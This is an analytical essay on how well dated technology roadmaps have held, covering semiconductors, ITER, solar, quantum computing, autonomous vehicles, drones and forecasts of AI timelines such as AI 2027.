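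The delay in extreme ultraviolet did surprisingly little damage, because the industry had other ways to make smaller chips. According to Nanowerk, people universally thought the existing light source was inadequate for features much below 100 nanometres. Engineers extended its use with a series of techniques, such as putting water between the lens and the silicon, until extreme ultraviolet was ready. People had therefore misjudged both when the new method would arrive and how long the old one would remain useful.

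The chip roadmap's forecasts for clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, were far too high. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) gives the 2001 edition's figures, which rise from 1.7 gigahertz (GHz) in 2001 to 6.7 in 2007 and, in the long-term table, to 11.5 in 2010 and 28.8 in 2016. Ordinary desktop processors in 2016 ran at about 4 GHz, so the forecast was about seven times the actual speed. Faster chips give off more heat, and by the mid-2000s manufacturers had reached the limit of what they could cool at a reasonable price. The 2007 edition cut the expected growth to at most 25% per generation of chips, and by 2013 the expected growth was about 4% a year.

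The US Department of Energy's SunShot programme, launched in February 2011, aimed to cut the cost of electricity from large solar plants by about three quarters, to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, by 2020. In September 2017 the department announced that the industry had met this target, though rooftop systems still had further to go. SunShot was a clear success as a target, but a grid operator who had used 2020 as a forecast would have been wrong by about three years. Under the 30% rule, arrival in September 2017 counts as a hit if "by 2020" means the start of that year, and as a miss if it means the end.

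ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. When its seven members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected it to start operating in 2016. The start date moved to 2019 in the 2010 plan, 2025 in the 2016 plan and 2034 in the 2024 plan. It has therefore slipped eighteen years in about eighteen years, a slip rate of about one. This slightly overstates the delay, because the 2034 start involves a more complete machine than the brief first test in the older plans. But the date for running the reactor on its full fusion fuel has also slipped, from 2027 in the 2010 plan to 2039 in the 2024 plan, a slip rate of about 0.86.

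In September 2020, IBM promised quantum chips with 127 qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, in 2021, 433 in 2022 and 1,121 in 2023. It unveiled each chip in the promised year. But a chip with more qubits is not necessarily more useful, because qubits make frequent errors. Alongside the 1,121-qubit chip, IBM introduced a 133-qubit chip with much lower error rates, and it built its next computers around the smaller chip.

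The roadmap changed accordingly. Kookaburra was a 4,158-qubit system due in 2025 in a 2022 edition, but in the 2025 edition it is a module for storing and processing error-protected information, due in 2026. IBM also expected outside researchers to confirm by the end of 2026 that quantum computers could beat ordinary ones on some problem. Its first large error-corrected machine, Starling, is meant to make long calculations practical and is due in 2029. On IBM's own schedule, the main practical benefits are still about three years away.

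| Roadmap and milestone | Original date | Revised dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors: extreme ultraviolet in volume production | About 2005–06 | About 2014 (TSMC's expectation in 2012) | 2019 |
| Semiconductors: clock speed of 28.8 GHz | 2016 | Later editions cut the growth rate | About 4 GHz in 2016 |
| SunShot: large solar plants at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour | 2020 | None | 2017 |
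| ITER: start of operation | 2016 | 2019, 2025, 2034 | Still under construction |
| IBM: chips with 127, 433 and 1,121 qubits | 2021, 2022 and 2023 | None | On time |
| IBM: system of 4,158 qubits | 2025 | IBM redefined the milestone for 2026 | Replaced by a different design |
| IBM: large error-corrected computer | 2029 | Unchanged in the 2025 edition | Still ahead |

### Why some dates held

Roadmaps seem to do best when they follow a steady trend. The price of solar panels had been falling by roughly a fifth with every doubling of total production since the 1970s, so SunShot mostly required that trend to continue. This fits with Albright's explanation for the good forecasts about computers, and with the success of trend analysis in Mullins's study. Clock speed had also followed a steady trend, but the trend ended because heat had been rising along with it. A planner who extends a trend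 should therefore find out what else has to keep growing or shrinking for it to continue.

It also helps to have one measurable quantity, because it is easy to check whether a chip has 433 qubits. But the quantity can stop reflecting the roadmap's purpose, as happened at IBM, where the qubit count rose on schedule while customers could learn little from it about what they could do with the machine. SunShot's measure was better because the cost of electricity is close to what buyers care about.

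Control over the inputs explains part of the contrast between IBM and ITER. IBM designs its own chips and can put more people on a late one. ITER's members supply most of its components, so a fault in one country's part can hold up assembly of the others. In 2022 the project found defects in sections of the reactor vessel and cracks in cooling pipes, and had to plan lengthy repairs. But a planner can apparently do without control if there are enough independent ways to reach the milestone. The Department of Energy controlled very little in SunShot, where much of the saving came from cheaper panels, made mainly in China by competing companies, and it didn't matter which of them succeeded. Chipmakers had a similar advantage when extreme ultraviolet lithography was late, because they could use another method in the meantime.

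The more untried steps a project has, the less likely it is to finish on time. Suppose a machine cannot run until ten new components are ready, and each has a 90% chance of being ready on time. If the delays are independent, the chance that all ten are on time is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With two new components it is 81%. ITER needs many things that nobody has built before, and extreme ultraviolet lithography needed a new light source powerful enough to process silicon at a commercial speed. Planners' estimates for each component are also likely to be too high, because people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take (the planning fallacy).

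These conditions come from a handful of cases, and Kott and Perconti are right that the reasons for the gap between information and physical technologies are "far from obvious". Still, the conditions suggest that in a roadmap for autonomous AI, a date for a given amount of computing power, which extends a long, measurable trend, deserves more trust than a date for AI that can safely work without supervision. The latter depends on several steps that nobody has yet taken, and on a definition of "safely" that people may still dispute when the date arrives.

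### Famous failures and surviving successes

The usual examples are a poor guide to how often roadmaps succeed. Scientific American's *Use It Better* collects some of the worst technology predictions ever made, and similar lists are easy to find because people enjoy reading confident mistakes. Many of these predictions wrongly said that a technology would fail. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* says that forecasts are generally too optimistic, but that wireless telephony and computers did better than even some of their inventors expected. Muehlhauser noticed that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list predictions that came true, while those who doubt it list ones that failed.

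Self-assessment also distorts the record. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has put his own accuracy at 78%, whereas Luu, an independent grader, puts it at 7%. The two counts may not cover the same predictions, but the gap is so wide that the choice of grader clearly matters.

Successful roadmaps are also more likely to survive. A company that meets its dates will keep publishing roadmaps, while one that misses them may quietly stop, and few people write about plans that sponsors abandon early. The four roadmaps compared here are subject to both this bias and a bias towards famous cases, since ITER is famous partly for being late and SunShot partly for being early. Comparing them can suggest why dates hold or slip, but not how often.

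*Public-Domain Roadmaps* (Phaal, 2011) provides a better sample. It lists more than 2,000 roadmaps that were freely available online, on subjects from catalysts to a degree course for US Navy torpedo crews. The list leaves out companies' private plans and anything that had disappeared from the web by 2011. But many of its entries have end dates that have passed, such as a Canadian roadmap for wireless technology from 2006 to 2016 and an American series for the chemical industry called "Vision 2020". If researchers drew fifty of these at random and only then looked up the results, they would have a much fairer estimate of how often dated roadmaps come true.

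## What happened to earlier dated plans for autonomous machines?

Governments and companies have set target dates for autonomous machines since at least the early 1980s, and five of those plans are documented well enough to compare their wording with the results. Like ITER and SunShot, these cases are famous, so they are mainly useful for showing which parts of a plan go wrong.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

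Japan's trade ministry wanted a computer for the 1990s that anyone could talk to, and a committee at JIPDEC, a government-backed computing organisation, spent two years working out what it should do. JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) divides the research into early, interim and final stages, with prototypes due in 1990, and gives numbers for many of its targets. The machines would understand speech, pictures and everyday language, and their intelligence would "approach that of a human being".

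| Application | Interim target | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 5,000 words | 100,000 words, in several languages |
| Question answering | 2,000 words and 1,000 rules | At least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules |
| Picture database | About 10,000 items | 100,000 items |
| Playing Go | About "subgrade No. 10" | About "grade 1" |

Most of these numbers measure a system's size, but a system that stores 100,000 words can still translate badly. The Go target was a better test because it compared the machine with people. If "grade 1" means first dan, the lowest master rank for amateurs, programs reached it around 2009.

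Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project, which began in April 1982, also made its later stages depend on earlier results. According to *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, planners would write the details of each stage only at the end of the previous one, and the budget would depend on what the researchers had achieved. JIPDEC wanted to narrow six candidate machine designs to three in the interim stage, and to one or two in the final stage.

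The hardware came fairly close to its schedule. KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat* dates the final stage to 1989–1992, after an extension to four years, so the finished prototypes were about two years late. Over the eleven years since the 1981 report, that is a slip rate of about 0.18, far lower than ITER's. Some intermediate steps slipped more. Gaines's *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* gives late 1984 as the date for a machine that would reason with many processors at once, but the project publicly demonstrated such work in 1988. The 1989 machine had 64 processors and the largest prototype eventually had 512, while an observer quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1989) remembered a promise of 1,000.

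The applications did much worse. The institute that ran the project concentrated on machines for logical reasoning, and in its early years did no direct research on how people and computers would converse. In June 1992 the New York Times reported that the project was ending without meeting many of its ambitious goals, in a story reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The institute concluded that it had achieved its initial goal, since it had built the world's fastest computer for processing knowledge. Both verdicts are defensible, but the institute judged the project against a narrower goal than the one that had alarmed the Americans.

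The newspaper's explanation was that the computer industry had changed direction. Special machines for logical reasoning seemed a wise choice in 1982, but by 1992 the industry did not want them. The project's gates missed this change because they mainly tested research progress, although continued demand for the result mattered more. JIPDEC had intended its reviews to track new trends in technology, but this evidently was not enough. After the project ended, a two-year follow-on moved its software to ordinary computers. In *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, one of the outside evaluations, Stevens advised Japan to concentrate basic research on software for general-purpose machines and leave the hardware to industry.

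Japan's Fifth Generation project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). Its plan was vague but had a firm date, and that was apparently enough to get people to coordinate, many of them working for Japan's rivals. Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, calls the original plan "rather broad and fuzzy" but credits the perceived threat from it with stimulating a national programme in Britain and a research consortium of American companies. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, adds that it changed how European governments organised research, in countries where companies and universities had barely been in contact.

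### DARPA's land vehicle

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched its Strategic Computing programme in 1983, partly in answer to Japan, and expected to spend $600 million on it between 1984 and 1988. One of its showpieces was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled truck that would drive itself. According to the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), the truck was to drive on roads at up to 10 km/h in 1985 and 80 km/h by 1990. It was to avoid fixed obstacles from 1986 and drive off-road at up to 5 km/h in 1987 and 10 km/h by 1989.

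The need to win money from Washington did much to shape these milestones. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate and Battle Management*, which draws on Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the programme, contrasts two of its leaders. Robert Kahn thought the technology was too uncertain to name specific applications in advance. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, also knew it was uncertain but was willing to name them, and he succeeded in selling the programme. Contractors could be vague about their methods too. In *Three Anecdotes from the DARPA Autonomous Land Vehicle Project*, Shapiro remembers a 300-page proposal that never mentioned a technical approach.

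According to Lockheed Martin, the truck drove just over half a mile at 3 mph (5 km/h) outside Denver on 31 May 1985, in front of 80 officials. That was about half the distance and half the top speed planned for 1985, with seven months of the year left. The truck later reached about 20 km/h on its test road, and in 1987 it crossed about 600 metres of rough ground at roughly 3 km/h. DARPA closed the vehicle project before 1990, so the 80 km/h run never took place.

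Another robot of the time shows how far off 80 km/h was. *Progress in Robot Road-Following* (Wallace, 1986) describes a vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University that followed roads at up to 1.08 km/h. It took three seconds to process each image and adjust its steering, so at top speed it moved 0.9 metres between adjustments. At 80 km/h it would have moved 67 metres, far enough to run off the road on most bends.

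In 1987 a German team led by Ernst Dickmanns used software that examined only small parts of each image to drive a van at 96 km/h on an empty stretch of autobahn. That was faster than DARPA had planned to go three years later. DARPA's planners had mostly set dates for increases in speed, but the hard part of driving was coping with varied conditions. Shadows, mud and the angle of the sun gave the American truck the most trouble, and software that found the edge of the road on one test could lose it on the next.

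### One third unmanned

In October 2000 the US Congress set two targets in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2001: one third of operational deep-strike aircraft should be unmanned by 2010, and one third of operational ground combat vehicles by 2015. Remotely controlled machines counted, so the targets required less autonomy than they might seem to. The act described the targets as goals, and the armed forces faced no penalty for missing them.

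They missed both targets by a wide margin. All long-range bombers still had crews in 2010. The Pentagon had cancelled its main programme for unmanned combat aircraft in 2006, and the demonstrator that the Navy developed from it, the X-47B, first flew in February 2011. The Army had planned to get robotic ground vehicles as part of Future Combat Systems, a much larger modernisation programme, which the defence secretary cancelled in 2009.

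Lawmakers set the aircraft goal without working out how fast the Air Force replaced its bombers, and that rate alone made the goal implausible. If bombers last 40 years and the Air Force replaces them at a steady rate, it replaces a quarter of the fleet in ten years. Even if every new bomber had been unmanned from the day the law passed, 25% of the fleet would have been unmanned in 2010, unless the Air Force had retired crewed aircraft early.

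Meanwhile, drones spread quickly in another role, surveillance, mainly because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan created a huge demand for it. By early 2012 the US armed forces had about 7,500 drones, roughly 41% of all their aircraft. More than 5,000 of these were Ravens, which a soldier launches by hand. A goal of making one third of all aircraft unmanned would have been met by then, but meeting it would have shown little about whether a machine could replace a bomber.

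The law's most important effect was probably on research. DARPA cited the ground-vehicle goal when it offered a prize for a driverless race across the Mojave Desert. No entrant finished in 2004, and the best covered about seven miles of the roughly 140-mile course. Five vehicles finished the 2005 race, which Stanford University's car Stanley won. According to the team's paper, quoted in R&D World, driving 66 centimetres further to the left on a mountain pass would often have been fatal.

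### Drones in civil airspace

In 2012 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to plan for the safe integration of civil drones into American airspace "as soon as practicable", but no later than 30 September 2015. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Audit Initiated of FAA's Oversight of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* cites predictions that suggest why lawmakers were in a hurry, including about 10,000 active drones in the United States within five years and over $89 billion of worldwide spending within ten. The law did not specify whether safety or the deadline took priority.

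By June 2014, the FAA had told the Inspector General's office that it would miss the 2015 date. The office's audit, *FAA Oversight of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2014), found that the FAA was still authorising flights case by case, partly because drones had a limited ability to detect and avoid other aircraft. The agency had no agreed standards for detect-and-avoid technology, as *Flying* reported. It also had no certification requirements or standard procedures for mixing drones with crewed aircraft.

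GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015), published two months before the deadline for integrating drones into US airspace, describes a phased approach that was still under way. When the deadline passed, businesses could fly drones only with individual exemptions. In June 2016, the small-drone rule let trained operators fly drones under 55 pounds for business without an exemption, normally below 400 feet, in daylight and within the operator's sight. Because the operator had to watch for other aircraft, the FAA could allow these flights before drones could reliably detect and avoid aircraft themselves.

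Flights beyond the operator's sight still needed special permission, and in 2024 Congress set new deadlines. It gave the FAA four months to propose a rule and 16 months after publishing the proposal to finish it. The FAA published its proposal on 7 August 2025, almost eleven months late (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). That delay pushed the second deadline back by the same amount, to 7 December 2026, without a further violation of the law. On 3 December the final rule was still under review at the White House office that checks regulations, where it had been since 10 July.

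Collision avoidance, the problem that auditors identified in 2014, is still the main obstacle. Under the FAA's proposed rule, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones, which shifts part of the burden of avoiding collisions to other pilots. The FAA reopened public comment on this in January 2026, and Congress's auditors later found gaps in its planning for collision avoidance. A five-year trial programme that ended in 2025 identified more challenges, and its successor will study drones at airports and across borders (Daleo, 2026, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*). Industry officials quoted by Aviation Week's *Waypoint* regard the coming rule as a starting point. The FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* describes the agency as still working toward full integration, more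 than eleven years after the date in the 2012 law.

The law failed as a schedule, but its default was safe. A missed deadline left the old restrictions in place instead of opening the airspace to aircraft that could not detect each other. Useful services were long delayed as a result. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects routine long-distance flights to transform emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics.

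### Driverless cars

The success of Stanley, the driverless car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, helped convince companies that driverless cars were close. In 2013 Nissan promised several commercially viable models by 2020. In 2016 Ford announced a car without a steering wheel or pedals for ride services in 2021, and in 2017 Britain's chancellor, Philip Hammond, wanted fully driverless cars on British roads by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk said he expected Tesla to have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. None of this happened on time. Ford closed the company developing its driverless system in 2022, and Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

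Experts also pushed back their dates. McKinsey, a consultancy, surveyed industry leaders in 2021 and again in 2023, and found that their expected dates had slipped by two to three years. That was at least as much time as had passed between the surveys, so the milestone was getting no nearer.

By then, people in Phoenix had been riding in driverless cars for three years. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened its service there to the public in October 2020. But the experts' dates were for large-scale use, and Waymo was expanding one area at a time.

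California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing autonomous cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them generally. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. A company has to submit evidence and safety plans to move up, and no permit turns into the next one on a set date. On 10 August 2023 the commission allowed Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

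Cruise kept that freedom for less than eleven weeks. On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then misclassified the type of collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It considered the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, because DMV officials had not at first learned about the dragging.

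Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later, and General Motors ended its funding for robotaxis in December 2024. General Motors had told investors in 2021 that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. Waymo kept its permits. The suspension shows that an evidence gate, unlike a date, can close again after it has opened. It also exposed a weakness of evidence gates, since regulators depended on Cruise for much of the evidence.

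Waymo has since expanded, reaching 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It added riders gradually in the three newest, Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Six weeks later, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone could hail a ride in San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio, but did not mention Denver. Later that month, it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

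In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day. Its cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Bloomberg's estimates by city, relayed by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, add up to at least 3,600 Waymo cars nationwide.

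Even Waymo, the leader, is far behind its old plans. In 2018 it expected to put up to 20,000 electric Jaguars into service within about two years of their launch, enough for perhaps a million trips a day. If the four million rides a month in Herger's headline is about right, Waymo was providing some 130,000 a day in 2026, about an eighth of that million. Permits and safety evidence do not explain all of the delay. Driverless cars are also expensive to develop, and Ford gave up largely because it no longer expected to make money from them soon. But whether a company could run cars without a driver in a city such as San Francisco depended on evidence, not on the date it had announced.

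### Why demonstrations came so much earlier

A van drove itself at motorway speed in 1987 and a car drove itself across a desert in 2005, but the public could not hail a driverless car until 2020. Planners had often set dates for something close to a demonstration and assumed that dependable service would follow within a few years. Engineers can choose the road, weather and hour for a demonstration and try again if it fails, whereas passengers travel in whatever conditions they find.

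After a successful demonstration, engineers spend most of their time on rare situations. Suppose a dangerous situation comes up once in a million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, will meet it about once every 100 days. Engineers need to see it several times in different forms before they can be confident of a fix. A fleet of 3,600 cars, each driving the same distance, will meet it about every three days. There are also a great many such situations, each with its own cause. One is a pedestrian thrown into a car's path by another vehicle, which few planners would have thought to put on a roadmap.

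A company needs a large fleet to find rare failures, but a regulator wants to know about them before allowing a large fleet. Staged permits are a reasonable compromise. A small fleet can reveal the more common failures while limiting the possible harm, and each expansion can reveal rarer ones. However, this makes the date of the final permit very hard to predict, because nobody knows how many rare failures are left.

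The delays had several other causes. The Fifth Generation's computers lost to cheaper general-purpose ones, and the bomber goal was set without regard to how long aircraft last. Drones did have a similar problem, since a pilot seldom meets another aircraft on a collision course but must avoid it every time that happens.

### Where general-purpose AI differs

General-purpose AI may well have the same lasting trouble with rare situations, but it can spread without anyone building vehicles. Waymo took six years to expand from one city to fourteen, while ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users about two months after its release in November 2022. A new model can reach every customer on the day it comes out, and businesses can connect it to their email or bank accounts that same day without a city permit.

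Users also tolerate more mistakes from AI systems than from self-driving cars. A car that handles 99% of junctions is useless without a driver, but a programmer can get a lot of value from an AI system that writes correct code 90% of the time, provided someone checks it. People therefore start using AI long before it is dependable, and some of them will gradually stop checking. Self-driving cars stayed off most roads for decades because it was hard to make them dependable, which gave regulators time to learn. Regulators have much less time with AI because people are already using it before it is dependable.

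Wide use uncovers rare failures faster. If customers give a system ten million tasks a day, a failure that happens once in a million tasks will occur about ten times on the first day, whereas a small test fleet of cars might have needed months to encounter an equivalent failure once. But those failures happen to customers, and to many of them at once if they all use the same model. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it as quickly as it released it, much as the DMV stopped Cruise, but nobody can suspend a model that people have already downloaded to run themselves.

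## Has AI kept to the dates set for it?

Driverless cars arrived years after nearly every date companies gave for them. General-purpose AI has a more mixed record. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast its test scores and revenue would rise, and expected governments, investors and the public to respond faster than they did. They have also repeatedly changed their estimates of when AI will take over AI research.

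### AI 2027, marked by its authors

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) contains probably the most detailed dated predictions about AI so far. Its scenario, published on 3 April 2025, runs from unreliable AI agents in mid-2025 to fully automated coding around the start of 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. It aimed at "predictive accuracy", unlike the same group's *AI 2040: Plan A*.

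The authors expected events to move more slowly than in their scenario. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for the intelligence explosion, but their median estimates were later. By the time of publication, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, and his co-authors' medians were later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which leaves about a one-in-five chance that things go faster.

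In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (12 February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's first nine months with what had happened. They estimated that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall.

At that pace, an event that the scenario puts *T* months after publication takes *T*/0.65 months. Automated coding, due after 21 months, would take 32 and arrive in late 2027. Superintelligence, due after 33 months, would take 51 and arrive in mid-2029. Each month completes only 0.65 months of the schedule and delays the end by 0.35 months, which is a slip rate of 0.35. Japan's Fifth Generation hardware slipped less, at 0.18, and ITER slipped far more. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which moved their range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

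The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives a pace of 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors preferred to average by category so that computing power would not dominate, because they are much less sure what a given amount of it will produce. That seems right for a forecast of capability, but it lowers the estimate by 10 to 19 percentage points, which is large compared with the 35-point gap between 65% and full pace.

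| Measure | *AI 2027*'s prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion by October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

A coding time horizon is the length of coding task, measured by how long a person would need, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, progress was slightly ahead of the group's April 2025 model, at 1.04 times the predicted pace. But the graph the group shared that month contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times the pace shown on it. Anyone who had planned from that graph would have concluded that AI was behind schedule.

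AI's contribution to AI research lagged the most. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. A randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that early-2025 tools made experienced programmers slower. The *AI 2027* group lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start of 2025, which put the whole series of estimates behind the scenario. Second Thoughts, a blog, objected that this speed-up was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and that the 65% figure mostly reflected measures like benchmark scores and data centre construction. One reply was that AI companies' revenue, which measures usefulness to paying customers, had since overtaken the scenario's forecast.

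By July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace at about 75%. The following month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%, depending on the measures and how they were averaged. Part of the improvement came from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor SWE-bench result. The biggest miss was on public attention to AI, which one survey suggested had hardly grown. China had also not merged its AI projects as the scenario described. Security was further behind schedule than capabilities. In the scenario, the leading company's security was good enough to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees by mid-2026, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead did not think that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that standard.

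### What a fixed plan would have assumed

The group's expected dates have changed much more than its grades. Its main milestone for most of this period was the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The expected dates for this milestone got later during 2025, and by December Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

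The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved the dates earlier again, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. If time horizons double steadily every four months, about six months of the total shift, or roughly a third, came from this change of opinion and not from the measured trend.

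By August the authors preferred to work from "coding uplift", meaning how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. In the simplest version of their model, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time of uplift minus one at five months, and the uplift needed for an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

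Small changes to the inputs move this date a long way. Anthropic's staff surveys implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. If the current uplift were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as something like a lower bound, the date would be spring 2030. Anthropic's staff had put their own uplift at about 4 in April. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Nobody could say with much confidence which of these numbers was right.

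The sharpest change came on 10 November. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, using internal data and staff interviews. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives the details. Anthropic's combined score on a set of tests had been rising by about 15 points a year, then by about 29 a year from October 2025. METR estimated that progress had sped up 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed was due to AI.

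*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*, on a measure similar to the one that had been furthest behind in February. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. The forecasters all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

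The evidence is thin for so large a change. It concerns one company, and METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about how hard the test questions are. METR thinks faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the specific evidence. The 80% is an acknowledged guess. Still, the authors' other methods pointed the same way. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their own model gave February 2027 with the new figure.

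Suppose that at each of these points a government had set a deadline for its safeguards one year before the date Kokotajlo then expected. One year is the low end of Alexander's estimate for getting data-centre monitoring equipment ready.

| Plan written | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Safeguards due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Late 2028 |
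| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2027 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | November 2026 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | During 2026 |

The December plan would have given the government nearly three years. Eleven months later, the same rule left it almost no time, even though the milestone in the last row is harder. Between December and August, Kokotajlo's date moved about two years earlier, a slip rate of about −3. None of the slip rates for chips, reactors or robots was nearly as large in either direction.

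More frequent revision would not always have helped. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a similar but slightly harder coding milestone was 2030. It later moved to 2032, then back to January 2030. A planner who kept the April date would have been closer to Lifland's August 2026 view than one who adopted the December 2025 update.

The medians also obscured how much the forecasters agreed. In August, Lifland's 10th-to-90th percentile range for the arrival of an automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Kokotajlo's from January 2027 to April 2030. The late ends of these ranges were decades apart, but all three forecasters gave at least a 10% chance of arrival by the end of June 2027. For planning safeguards, that date matters more than any of the medians.

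None of this shows that the November dates are right. The milestone has not arrived, so the dates reflect changes of opinion among people who were surprised twice in two years.

### How other forecasters did

Forecasts whose dates have passed are more informative. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, but few had much. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

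| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competition problems | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
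| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The survey also covered the risk levels OpenAI assigns to its models. Forecasters gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise and a 65% chance for autonomy, and both did. The level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons also rose, though forecasters had given that only a 30% chance, mainly because they did not expect AI to be much help to people without expertise.

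The error on revenue is the most striking. It came partly from a stale baseline. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Starting from the true figure, respondents who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19.2 billion. That would have closed less than a quarter of the gap between forecast and actual revenue, because revenue grew by a factor of 4.8.

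People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on these questions than people who expected them later. A good record of predicting test scores a year ahead therefore does not help anyone choosing an expert to write a roadmap decide whose dates for the 2030s to believe.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred. Todd had predicted a best score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

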